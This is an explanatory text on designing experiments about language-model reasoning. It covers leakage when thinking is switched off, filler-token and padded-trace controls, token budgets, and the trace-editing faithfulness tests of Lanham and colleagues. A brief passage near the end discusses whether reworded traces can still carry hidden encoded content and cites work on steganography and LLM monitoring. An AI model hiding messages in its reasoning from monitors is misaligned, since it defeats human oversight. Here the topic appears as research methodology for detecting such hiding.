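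The same model can also behave differently depending on how the experimenter accesses it. Users can't turn off thinking for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude app, but developers can through the API. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* says that GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, while earlier models default to medium effort, so someone who left the setting blank for GPT-5.1 and an earlier model would be comparing two different conditions. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* warns that older OpenAI reasoning models use hidden reasoning tokens even when the thinking budget in Docker's agent software is set to "none". According to Tinfoil, the parameter that turns thinking on or off in some other models has no effect on GLM-5.3.

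Newer Claude models hide their thinking text by default, as Docker also notes, so a model may have reasoned even when its trace is empty. Token counts are better evidence. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, which an experimenter can save for every item. Any count above zero means the model reasoned on that item, whatever the setting was called.

### Detecting leakage

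A count of zero rules out hidden reasoning, but the model may still reason in its visible answer. Experimenters check for this leakage by measuring output length, counting reasoning markers such as "wait" and "hmm", and having a judge model read the replies. Wang and colleagues used all three methods in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older standard model, on MATH500 (500 competition problems), the 2024 AIME and GPQA (difficult science questions).

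| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 703 | 1,729 | 775 |
| Tokens per answer, Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 958 | 4,062 | 1,365 |
| Tokens per answer, Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 4,384 | 11,395 | 7,451 |
| Total markers, Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 646 | 184 | 616 |
| Total markers, Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 83,703 | 12,184 | 66,152 |

Qwen2.5 wrote no markers. (The figure of 646 is for the AIME in the paper's main text but for MATH500 in its table.) The switch clearly reduces reasoning in Qwen3-8B, but its replies are still longer than the older model's, especially on the AIME.

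Two models might differ in length simply because of their style, so a second experiment is more informative. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen2.5 model on direct answers alone and another on a mixture of direct answers and long traces. On MATH500, the first copy averaged 430 tokens, wrote no markers and scored 53%. The mixed copy, with thinking off, averaged 2,971 tokens, wrote 64,622 markers and scored 77%. Training on traces had evidently affected its direct answers. But on the AIME, the mixed copy averaged only 854 tokens and wrote a single marker. Leakage on one test is a poor guide to leakage on another, so it makes sense to check for it on the items the experiment will use.

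For the third method, the team had GPT-OSS-20B classify each reply as showing no reasoning, implicit reasoning (the thinking block is empty but the visible answer contains reasoning) or explicit reasoning (the reasoning is inside the block). The judge found implicit reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies that three Qwen3 models wrote with thinking off, depending on the model and the test.

In this round of tests, Qwen3-8B's thinking-off replies to the AIME contained only 24 markers in total, yet the judge found implicit reasoning in 98% of the replies. A model can write out a long derivation without writing "wait". In *Path-Lock Expert*, Qwen3-4B with thinking off averaged 12,506 tokens per AIME answer but only 0.17 markers. A low marker count is therefore weak evidence that there was no leakage, though a high count is good evidence that there was some.

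Marker lists also need to fit the model. Liu and Honavar compiled one list from Qwen3's thinking, with words such as "wait" and "perhaps", and another from MiniCPM's, with words such as "since" and "suppose". In thinking mode, Qwen3 used words from its own list about 19 times per 1,000 words, while MiniCPM used those words only 5 times. Applying the Qwen3 list to MiniCPM would have missed most of its markers.

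The judge's figures should also be read with caution. In an example that Wang and colleagues print, the prompt asks the model to "reason step by step" even with thinking off. Any working in the reply is partly a response to that instruction, so an experimenter should delete such phrases before attributing the working to a failure of the switch. The judge results also cover only Qwen3 models. Qwen2.5's replies, at around 700 tokens per MATH500 problem, probably contain ordinary working that the same judge would label implicit reasoning. Running the judge on those replies, and on some that contain only an answer, would show what it counts as implicit reasoning.

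### How training can increase leakage

Developers often train a hybrid model further with thinking off, hoping to improve its direct answers. If the score rises, the model may have become better at answering directly, or it may have started to reason in its visible answers, which is called leakage. Liu and Honavar tried to measure how much of the gain comes from leakage.

They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B with thinking off, using three methods: GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours attempts scoring above their group's average; supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces; and self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. They tested the models on 120 problems, 30 from each of four mathematics competitions, and sampled 16 answers per problem.

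To locate thinking inside the network, the researchers averaged each original model's layer 20 activations over the text it wrote with thinking on, then subtracted the same average for the text it wrote with thinking off. They scaled the resulting direction so that the original model is at 0 with thinking off and at 1 with thinking on. Models whose scores improved had generally moved along this direction towards 1.

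Steering tests whether the movement matters. Liu and Honavar took the original Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, and added a multiple of the direction to its activations at every token it wrote, without changing its weights. Its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 33.5% with one full step and to 45.1% with two. The best trained version scored 47.2%, so steering reproduced about 93% of the gain from training. The replies also grew from 4,268 tokens to 14,587, compared with 9,293 for the trained version.

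They then steered in the opposite direction. They took the trained version and subtracted exactly as much of the direction as training had added, which lowered its accuracy from 47.2% to 34.9%. The share of the gain that depends on the movement, which they call the leakage ratio, is the accuracy lost by this subtraction divided by the total gain from training:

(47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8) = 12.3 / 29.4 = 42%

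Liu and Honavar ran this test on fifteen checkpoints (saved versions of the models). In the nine where accuracy had improved and the activations had moved towards thinking, the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%. Four had no useful gain from which to calculate the ratio, and two had become worse while moving away from thinking. Undoing the movement in these two meant adding the direction, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points in each. That gain is small, but an intervention that simply damaged the model would have lowered accuracy.

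The 79% is the least reliable of these figures. It comes from a self-distilled Qwen3-8B whose accuracy fell from 33.1% to 21.0% while the share of repetitive responses rose from 5% to 28%, so repetition may account for some of the lost accuracy. Repetition is unlikely to explain the overall result, because most of the loss across the checkpoints remained when Liu and Honavar counted only responses that ended normally.

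The control directions are also less informative for the Qwen models than for MiniCPM. Subtracting the movement along the two control directions left the Qwen models' accuracy almost unchanged, but training had moved these models so little along those directions that there was almost nothing to subtract. Training had moved MiniCPM substantially along one of them, and subtracting that movement did not reduce its accuracy.

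The supervised fine-tuning results are not very surprising, since the training examples were themselves reasoning traces. The GRPO results are more interesting because the ratios were still around 50% even though the reward depended on the answer. Liu and Honavar add that a single direction may not capture all leakage, so the rest of the gain isn't necessarily an improvement in direct answering.

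Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a month later with a different method. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B with thinking off and tested them on 90 AIME problems. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its replies grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and its reflection words increased from 1.3 per reply to 13.

They also devised a measure that needs no word list. The original model computes the probability of a reply's tokens after a thinking-on prompt and after a thinking-off prompt, and the score is the difference. In 94% of pairwise comparisons, the trained 8B model's reply scored as more like thinking than the original model's thinking-off reply. An experimenter working with an open-weight model can use this score alongside a judge.

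To test for causation, the team ran the trained and original models on the same tokens and swapped their activations within an eight-dimensional subspace at nearly every layer. They built this subspace from the differences between the two modes on identical text. Liu and Honavar derived their direction from different text in each mode, so it could also have reflected differences in what the model was writing about.

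The original 8B model got 34 of 180 answers right, and the trained model got 74. Replacing the trained model's values in the eight-dimensional space with the original's lowered its score to 44, removing 75% of the 40-answer gain. Replacing the original model's values with the trained model's raised its score to 54, half of the gain. Using an eight-dimensional space built from the general variation in the activations removed 22% of the gain, and using a random one had almost no effect. With 180 answers per condition, a few answers either way would change these percentages noticeably.

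Swapping only the single direction between the two modes removed 22% of the gain, much less than the 42% Liu and Honavar found for their best GRPO-trained version of the same model, Qwen3-8B. The two studies used different methods to build the directions and intervene on them, so the percentages depend partly on method. Both sets of results still support the claim that a large part of the gain depends on activity associated with thinking mode.

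Zhu and colleagues found another sign of this when they tripled the change that training had made to the model's weights. The model then wrote the tag that closes a thinking block in 51% of its replies, although the block was already closed. The original model never did this in 1,260 replies with thinking off. The tag appeared about nine-tenths of the way through a reply, where the model would normally finish thinking. Accuracy never exceeded 72% at any multiple they tried, just short of the original model's 74% with thinking on.

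The reward depended only on the final answer. But among attempts at the same question, the correct ones tended to look slightly more like thinking than the wrong ones, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded thinking. A model's thinking-off setting can therefore become less effective from one version to the next, and an evaluator who compares thinking-off scores across versions should check each version for leakage.

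### Agents can reason in several places

Agents make a reasoning-off condition harder to build because they write a lot of text before their final answer. In Moghe and Chin's larger system for ARC-AGI-1, for example, five "explorers" study the example grids and summarize the patterns they find. Five "definers" then read the summaries and write Python programs meant to carry out the rule. Both kinds of agent can also use a think tool to write private notes between actions, even though DeepSeek V3.2's own thinking mode is off throughout.

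Moghe and Chin removed the think tool from the definers only. Pass@2, the share of puzzles with at least one correct answer out of two submitted, fell from 57.50% to 51.75%. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −9.00 to −2.50 percentage points. The interval comes from resampling puzzles, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary across reruns of the whole system.

The 5.75 points measure the value of one scratchpad in a system with several others. The explorers kept their think tools, and the definers could still read the explorers' summaries. The definers' tool for submitting programs also had a reasoning field before the code. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that the test doesn't separate the benefit of private notes from that of extra tokens. Removing the scratchpad cut the cost per puzzle by 32%.

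To build an agent that doesn't reason in text at all, an experimenter would have to close all these channels, along with messages between agents and comments in code. That could cripple the agent, since some of this text also carries information it needs. It is often more useful to remove one channel at a time and name that channel when reporting the result, as in "without the definers' think tool".

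Provider settings can also leave channels for reasoning open. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the "between_tools" setting turns off Claude Sonnet 5.5's up-front thinking, but its name suggests that the model can still think between tool calls. The setting may be enough for a single question without tools, but not for an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also reuse reasoning from earlier turns by default, so an experimenter who switches reasoning off partway through a conversation should start a new conversation or set the model to use only the current turn's reasoning.

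### Repairing, relabelling or dropping a leaky arm

Experimenters should choose the test for leakage before the main run and try it on a pilot sample of the real items. A reasonable standard for a reasoning-off arm is no hidden reasoning tokens on any item and visible reasoning in at most 5% of replies, according to a judge whose verdicts the experimenter has checked by hand. If the arm fails, the next step depends on whether the experimenter can close the leak and whether they know its size.

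**Repair** is appropriate if the leak can be closed without changing the weights. For visible leakage, this usually means removing any request to show working and using the same answer schema in both arms, with a reasoning field only in the scratchpad arm. Every item then needs to be run again. Deleting the leaky replies instead would bias the comparison, because models tend to leak on hard questions. Suppose a model in the reasoning-off arm answers 60 easy questions directly, getting 48 right, and reasons visibly on 40 hard ones. With those 40 replies deleted, the arm scores 80%, so a scratchpad arm that scores 75% on all 100 questions would look worse.

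A tight limit on output length is a poor fix for leakage because it cuts off long replies before they reach an answer, which exaggerates the benefit of the scratchpad. Retraining can reduce leakage, but it produces a different model. The design in *Path-Lock Expert* gives each mode its own set of weights in part of every layer. On the AIME, a Qwen3-4B model with this design averaged 0.35 markers per thinking-off answer, compared with 6.01 after ordinary fine-tuning, but its answers still averaged 4,101 tokens.

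**Relabeling** the arm makes sense if the experimenter can't close the leak but has measured it, and the two arms still differ clearly in how much the model reasons. An accurate label is "thinking mode off" rather than "no reasoning." Qwen3-8B's gap between modes on the AIME, for example, is a gap between less reasoning and more. Such a gap is a minimum for the full effect of reasoning only if additional reasoning always helps. In the experiments by Kou and colleagues, the effect changed direction as the token budget grew.

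An experimenter should drop the reasoning-off arm if they can't tell how much the model reasoned, if the amounts of reasoning in the two arms largely overlap, or if repetition and missing answers cause many of the arm's failures. A model that always reasons has no reasoning-off arm, but an experimenter can still compare its effort levels as long as they report the result as a comparison of less reasoning with more.

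## Separating the content of reasoning from its length

A higher score with thinking on could come from the content of the trace or from the extra forward passes its tokens allow. To separate the two, an evaluation needs extra arms in which the model gets the tokens without the reasoning, or similar reasoning in fewer tokens.

### Parallel and serial computation

Suppose a network has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and there is a row of dots between the question and the answer. The network could look up tungsten at some of the dots and carbon at others. Because the dots are already in the prompt, the network can process them in parallel. But the dots don't let it take more steps in a row. Results only move up through the layers, so a result from the top layer at one dot can't go back to the bottom layer at the next.

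Written reasoning can feed intermediate results back into the model, such as the carried 1 in 29 + 57. Once the model has written tungsten's atomic number, 74, later passes can build on it. This serial computation needs tokens that depend on earlier results. A model that writes its own dots gains no serial steps, because the next dot is the same whatever the network has computed.

In theory, written reasoning probably lets a transformer solve more problems than padding does. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and plenty of padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class that fixed-depth circuits can solve if they are wide enough. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) summarizes results showing that a transformer with enough written reasoning can solve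 any problem in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P is larger than TC⁰. These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, so they don't show what any trained model does with a row of dots.

The usual controls each remove something different from the full trace.

| Control | What the model has before it answers | What the full trace adds |
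|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Dots, numbers or words that are the same for every question | Relevant content and serial computation |
| Equal-length padding | Its finished trace with every token blanked out | The trace's content |
| Shuffled trace | The same material in random order | Order |
| Irrelevant trace | Fluent reasoning about something else | Relevance to the question |
| Capped or extended budget | Part of its own trace, or more than it would have written | More or less reasoning of the same kind |
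| Short answers and a vote | Several independent attempts with the same total tokens | The chance to build on earlier steps |

No control completely separates content from serial computation, because later steps can use a result only if a token carries it. If filler tokens don't help, the experimenter can conclude that extra parallel computation wasn't enough, but not that computation was irrelevant.

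### What filler tokens do

Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that filler did not help the models of the time, but it does help some newer ones. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models without reasoning training. They told the models to answer immediately and gave them five worked examples that also contained filler.

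| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | |
| Two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in an unnamed word | The last letter of Haryana's capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chained equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

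Kimi K2 got an easier version of the equations. The net gain understates how much filler changed DeepSeek's answers on the two-fact task. About 9% of them went from wrong to right, so roughly 6% must have gone from right to wrong. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning-trained model, also improved on the equations with an empty thinking block, from 31% to 46%. A 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained four points on the letters task and did not improve on addition.

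The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. The model's computation at each token can't use later tokens, so it can't use filler before the question to work on the answer. Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the dots held information about the question. They ran DeepSeek on pairs of questions such as "fact A plus 93" and "fact B plus 93", then replaced the network's stored states at the second question's dots with those from the first. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

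The chain of equations is short enough to solve in one pass, although it looks like a serial task. When the team translated DeepSeek's internal states into tokens, the intermediate values appeared across the filler dots in the same layer order as they do without filler. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This suggests that filler spreads an ordinary single pass over more positions, though the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

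Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that the choice of filler can affect whether accuracy rises or falls. They tested Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication with 17 types of filler, including dots, Fibonacci numbers, US states and animal names. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 types lowered accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, and all 17 raised it when the prompt contained ten. The types that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most when examples were included.

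Results also varied by model and task. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 72% to 82% on multiplication and from 46% to 57% on multi-step arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication and lost two on multi-step arithmetic. Counting didn't help Qwen3-235B on either task, although every type of filler helped it count the variables in a piece of code.

Three of the study's results show how a filler arm can go wrong.

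Comparing against the wrong baseline can greatly overstate the effect of filler. Qwen3.5-397B got 0% of multiplications right with no examples in the prompt and 90.6% with ten. Adding Fibonacci filler to the ten-example prompt raised this to 92.1%. Someone who compared that score with an ordinary arm that had no examples and reasoning turned off would credit the filler with 92 points instead of 1.5.

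The same model's score fell from 90.6% to zero when the filler was animal names, fruits or the NATO alphabet. The model had abandoned the short answer format and was writing very long replies, so the drop is little evidence of whether it can compute over animal names.

**Selective deletion.** When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to count before answering the arithmetic problems, it reasoned openly in about 61% of its outputs. They discarded those, and the remaining outputs scored 67%, compared with a baseline of 46%. When they instead blocked the reasoning by starting the reply with "Answer:", the score was 57%, so about half of the apparent gain came from keeping the easier problems. Opus 4.6 reasoned openly in about 90% of its outputs, and its interface doesn't let users start the reply, so its reported gain of 30 points deserves little weight.

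Even a real gain may not come from work on the question. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. It still scored 60.7% when the filler could not attend to anything before it, including the question. The filler might have helped by shifting the positions of later tokens or by absorbing attention. The transplant result for DeepSeek was different, so neither mechanism should be assumed for a new model.

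A filler control therefore needs several types of filler, such as dots, counting and a list of words, and a baseline with the same examples, instructions and answer prefix but no filler. Another arm with the filler before the question would show whether extra length alone has an effect. It's best to match fillers by token count, since a dot may be one token and a number two. The results should include every type, because the best of many will look good by chance. If each measured gain has an independent random error of one point, the best of 17 useless fillers will appear to gain about 1.8 points on average.

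### Replacing a finished trace

Filler arms measure how extra positions affect a model that hasn't reasoned. An experimenter can test whether a model uses the content of a trace it has written by blanking out the trace and keeping its length. Deleting the trace would change the length of the input as well as its content. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, used this method on a driving model that reads camera images, writes a trace and then chooses a direction. They replaced everything between the thinking tags with padding tokens and recalculated the probability of the correct decision.

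The measure is log p(decision | own trace) − log p(decision | padding). It averaged 1.81 when the model chose a direction and 0.09 when it planned a path. If these are natural logarithms, the correct direction was about six times as probable with the trace as with padding, while the correct path was only 9% more probable.

A high value shows that the model depends on its trace, but not that the trace improves its answers. A version trained without traces chose directions slightly better, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed and false answers) of 73.5 against 72.1. The model had also probably never seen a thinking block full of padding, and an unfamiliar input can lower its confidence even if the missing content didn't matter.

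An irrelevant trace looks more natural but may contain a wrong conclusion. When Lin and colleagues gave the model the same mismatched trace for every image, its F1 score fell to 11.8, far below that of the version with no trace, evidently because the trace misled it. A better control for length would use reasoning about an unrelated subject and remove any statement that could be mistaken for an answer.

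Shuffling a reasoning trace keeps its vocabulary. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled traces for the 2025 AIME at several levels and made each model continue from "Thus, the answer is".

| Text before the answer | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
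| Words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Random words | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| No trace | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The order of reasoning may matter even if shuffling a finished trace barely changes accuracy, because the trace usually states its answer and the model may only have to find it. When Chen and colleagues masked all the digits, accuracy fell to zero, but AIME answers are whole numbers, so this also removed the answer. The order may have mattered a great deal while the model was writing the trace. It also mattered more on programming problems. According to the paper's summary, shuffling lines lowered accuracy by under half a point in all three subjects tested, but its results table shows OLMo falling from 55.9% to 46.3% on code.

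The fixed answer prefix prevents the model from reasoning in its answer. Without a trace, DeepSeek scored 46% on the AIME when it could write freely and 0% when it had to answer immediately.

The programming results also show why an altered trace needs a random-text baseline. With the prefix, DeepSeek scored 0% on code without a trace, 20.8% with a token-shuffled trace, and 17.9% with completely random tokens. Without the random-token result, the gain from the shuffled trace could be mistaken for information recovered from it.

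Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, addressed the copying problem by masking numbers. They rewrote traces in short and long versions that described the same calculations, then asked models to finish from each. Models usually scored one to four points higher with the long versions, though many of the individual differences could have been due to chance. On arithmetic tests, the advantage was about three times as large when they masked every number. Filler of the same length gave no advantage, so the wording evidently helped in a way that extra positions did not.

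Rewritten traces have the same weakness as shuffled and padded ones, which is that the model would not have produced them itself. In a pilot, Wang and Reid compared 335 long rewrites with what the model would have written, and every one differed at the first token.

### Several short answers at equal cost

An experimenter can divide the tokens of one long trace among several short attempts and take the most common answer. This method is called self-consistency, and Kou and colleagues list a token-matched version among their comparisons. If a full trace averages 3,600 tokens and a short attempt 400, nine short attempts use the same number of tokens as one full trace. The short attempts can't build on one another, so if the full trace is still more accurate, it has probably benefited from its longer chain of steps.

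Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to answer. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent attempts is right 73% of the time. If the model gets the question right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, voting would leave the average at 50%, so it helps to report results by difficulty.

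"Equal cost" also needs a definition. Nine attempts at a question with a 2,000-token prompt use 18,000 prompt tokens, while a single long attempt uses 2,000. Matching the number of generated tokens is the natural choice for studying reasoning, but the price of the two conditions may still differ considerably.

### Changing the budget without changing the mode

Token budgets let the experimenter vary the amount of genuine reasoning. Kou and colleagues distinguish changing the budget from changing the mode. When they cap Qwen3's thinking at 128 or 1,024 tokens, the template stays the same and only the number of thinking tokens changes. Turning thinking off also changes the template, and changing the effort level of OpenAI's gpt-oss models also changes the system prompt. Kou and colleagues base their claims about the effect of the amount of reasoning only on the budget changes.

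The no-reasoning baseline can depend on how the experimenter turns reasoning off. The 28-point drop in how often Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" was measured against the model's own off switch. The drop was 40 points when measured against the thinking template with an immediately closed block. The set of items was small, so part of this 12-point difference may be chance, but a difference that size could easily distort the start of a dose-response curve.

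A dose-response experiment on an open-weight hybrid model could use the thinking template throughout, with budgets of 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and a final arm in which the model stops by itself. Every item runs several times at every budget, with the same sampling settings and answer prefix. When a trace reaches its budget, the software inserts only the closing tag, without a phrase about limited time. At a budget of zero, it does this immediately. Additional arms with filler tokens in place of reasoning, at two or three of the same lengths, would show how much of the curve can be reproduced by extra token positions. Results with thinking switched off can appear on the same graph, but as a separate point.

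The graph should show how many tokens the model actually used. If 70% of traces end before 1,024 tokens, raising the cap from 1,024 to 2,048 can affect only the other 30%, so an average gain of three points would mean a gain of ten points on those traces.

The experimenter can run the model separately for each token budget or cut one full trace at several points. Cutting one trace reduces random variation because each longer portion contains the shorter ones. On a larger set of items, Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B read "some" as "not all" 36% of the time with an empty trace, 52% after the first 128 tokens and 1% with the full trace. With either method, the model gets no warning that it will be interrupted, so the curve describes unfinished reasoning. A model told to be brief might use its 128 tokens quite differently.

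To extend a trace, the software can replace the closing tag with a word such as "Wait" and let the model continue. That word also prompts the model to reconsider its answer, so any change could come from the word rather than the added length. Forcing an answer immediately after "Wait" would measure the effect of the word alone.

### Why the model's own choice of length misleads

Sorting existing traces by length can't replace assigning budgets, because models usually write more on harder questions. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that response length rose with difficulty on MATH-500. It also reports that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers tended to have longer traces than its right ones, but this doesn't mean the extra length caused the errors.

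In a hypothetical test with 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, a long trace raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on both, from 85% to 95% on the easy questions and from 30% to 40% on the hard ones. The model writes long traces for 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short traces | 68 of 80 right | 6 of 20 right | 74% |
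| Long traces | 19 of 20 right | 32 of 80 right | 51% |

Long traces look 23 points worse, even though they help on every kind of question. The same confounding can affect measures other than accuracy. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that models' internal states seemed to follow less direct paths on harder problems. But longer paths are less direct simply because they are longer, and correcting for length changed the result.

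A standard adjustment for difficulty won't necessarily separate the content of reasoning from its length. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that trace length tracked difficulty on problems close to the training data but not on problems with a different structure.

It is better to compare several attempts at the same question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each attempt's length against the average for correct attempts at that question. Length made little difference on the easy or hardest questions. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest near that average or slightly below it. The method itself may produce part of this peak, because if a question has only two correct attempts, both are necessarily close to their own average, while the wrong ones can be any length.

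Attempts at one question can still differ in approach, and a model may write more after a bad start. Wang and Reid therefore sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired shorter and longer attempts that followed the same plan. The longer attempt in each pair was at least 1.5 times the length of the shorter. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but it fell to nearly zero once they held the plan fixed. Across 13 reasoning-trained models from developers other than DeepSeek, the longer attempt was 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500. Across five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, it was 1.9 points more accurate. Using a second judge of whether plans matched gave similar results for both groups, but changed the estimate for standard models from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4.

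The pair also had models label the extra text without telling them which attempt was right. DeepSeek's models more often used the extra text to check a result or substitute it back into the problem when the longer attempt was the correct one. Restating and elaborating did not distinguish correct longer attempts from incorrect ones in any group of models.

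## Editing the reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it

Comparing longer and shorter attempts shows which kinds of trace tend to accompany correct answers. To test whether a particular answer depends on its trace, an experimenter can edit the trace, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

### Five edits and two ways to finish

In one multiple-choice question from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, 30% of people in an imaginary nation own a TV, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model has to find what percentage of the population owns at least four. It writes that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, then names the matching option. An experimenter could edit this trace in five ways.

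| Edit | What the experimenter does | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the trace after a chosen sentence and asks for the answer | The trace gets shorter as well as less informative |
| Mistake insertion | Changes 24% to 20%, deletes what follows and lets the model write the rest | The model may notice the mistake and fix it |
| Paraphrase | Has another model reword part of the trace | The rewording may lose or add a detail |
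| Corruption at one position | Puts errors in the beginning, middle or end and keeps everything else | The intact text may contradict the errors |
| Answer-line removal | Deletes the sentence that names the answer and keeps the working | The trace ends in an unusual way |

The experimenter also has to decide whether the model reads the whole edited trace and then answers, or continues writing from the point of the edit. If the experimenter changes 24% to 20% in a finished trace, the original 7.2% is still there a line later, and the model can copy it. A model that continues from the edit doesn't have that line, so it has to calculate 6%, notice the error, or get the answer some other way.

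*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) favors having the model continue from the edited reasoning, because a model that is shown a full trace and then asked for the answer in a new request can solve the problem again from the question. The paper sorts the continuations into three outcomes: the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error, corrects the error openly, or carries it through to a wrong answer. A score that only records whether the answer changed would not distinguish the first two.

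### The original tests

Most of these edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The team, mostly at Anthropic, sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

In the truncation test, the evaluator cuts each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asks the model for an answer at each cut. The evaluator then records how often these answers match the one the model gave after the full trace. If the match rate is high early on, the rest of the trace rarely changes the answer.

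They summarized each curve by the area over it (AOC). In an invented example, the answer matches the original 40% of the time with no trace, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% as each quarter of the trace is added. Averaging neighboring points gives 45%, 55%, 70% and 90%. The mean of those is 65%, so the AOC is 0.35. An AOC of 0 would mean that truncation never changed the answer.

| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
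|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The accuracy gained from a trace doesn't always track how often truncating it changes the answer. The trace raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA, where truncation often changed the answer, and by less than one point on ARC Easy, where it almost never did. But on LogiQA the trace changed many answers and raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. The two measures can differ because AOC counts every changed answer, whether the change helps or hurts, while gains and losses cancel out in accuracy.

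AOC also depends on the number of options. A model that guesses among five options will match its final answer about a fifth of the time, so AOC can't get near 1 even when the answer depends entirely on the trace. This makes small differences between tasks hard to interpret.

In the mistake test, a separate model wrote a wrong version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of the mistakes plausible. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as under truncation.

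In another test, replacing the trace with dots did not raise accuracy, although some newer models do gain from filler, as described above. In a further test, paraphrasing the trace barely lowered accuracy, which suggested that its choice of words did not encode useful hidden information. The team reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest, because the last sentences almost always stated the answer and a fully reworded trace would have revealed it.

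The paraphrase result is decent evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against hidden content in general, because rewording by a language model can leave some kinds of encoded content intact, as *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues.

Lanham and colleagues also compared model sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. They suspected that larger models rely less on a trace because they can often answer without it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern across languages. On knowledge tasks, inserted mistakes and paraphrases affected answers more in languages with fewer resources, where a model presumably knows less. Scores from these tests can therefore change with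 the model or the task.

### What later work has changed

Lanham and colleagues checked whether the answer changed. Many later studies, including *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), measure how much its probability changed, which catches effects that a yes-or-no score misses. If an edit lowers the probability of the chosen option from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still chooses it, but the edited text clearly mattered.

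Two studies report AOC for truncation but define it differently. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) cuts at every fifth of the trace and tracks accuracy, while Lanham and colleagues tracked agreement with the model's own final answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer at every cut has an AOC of 0 when it is based on agreement and a quite different value when it is based on accuracy, so values from the two studies shouldn't go in one table.

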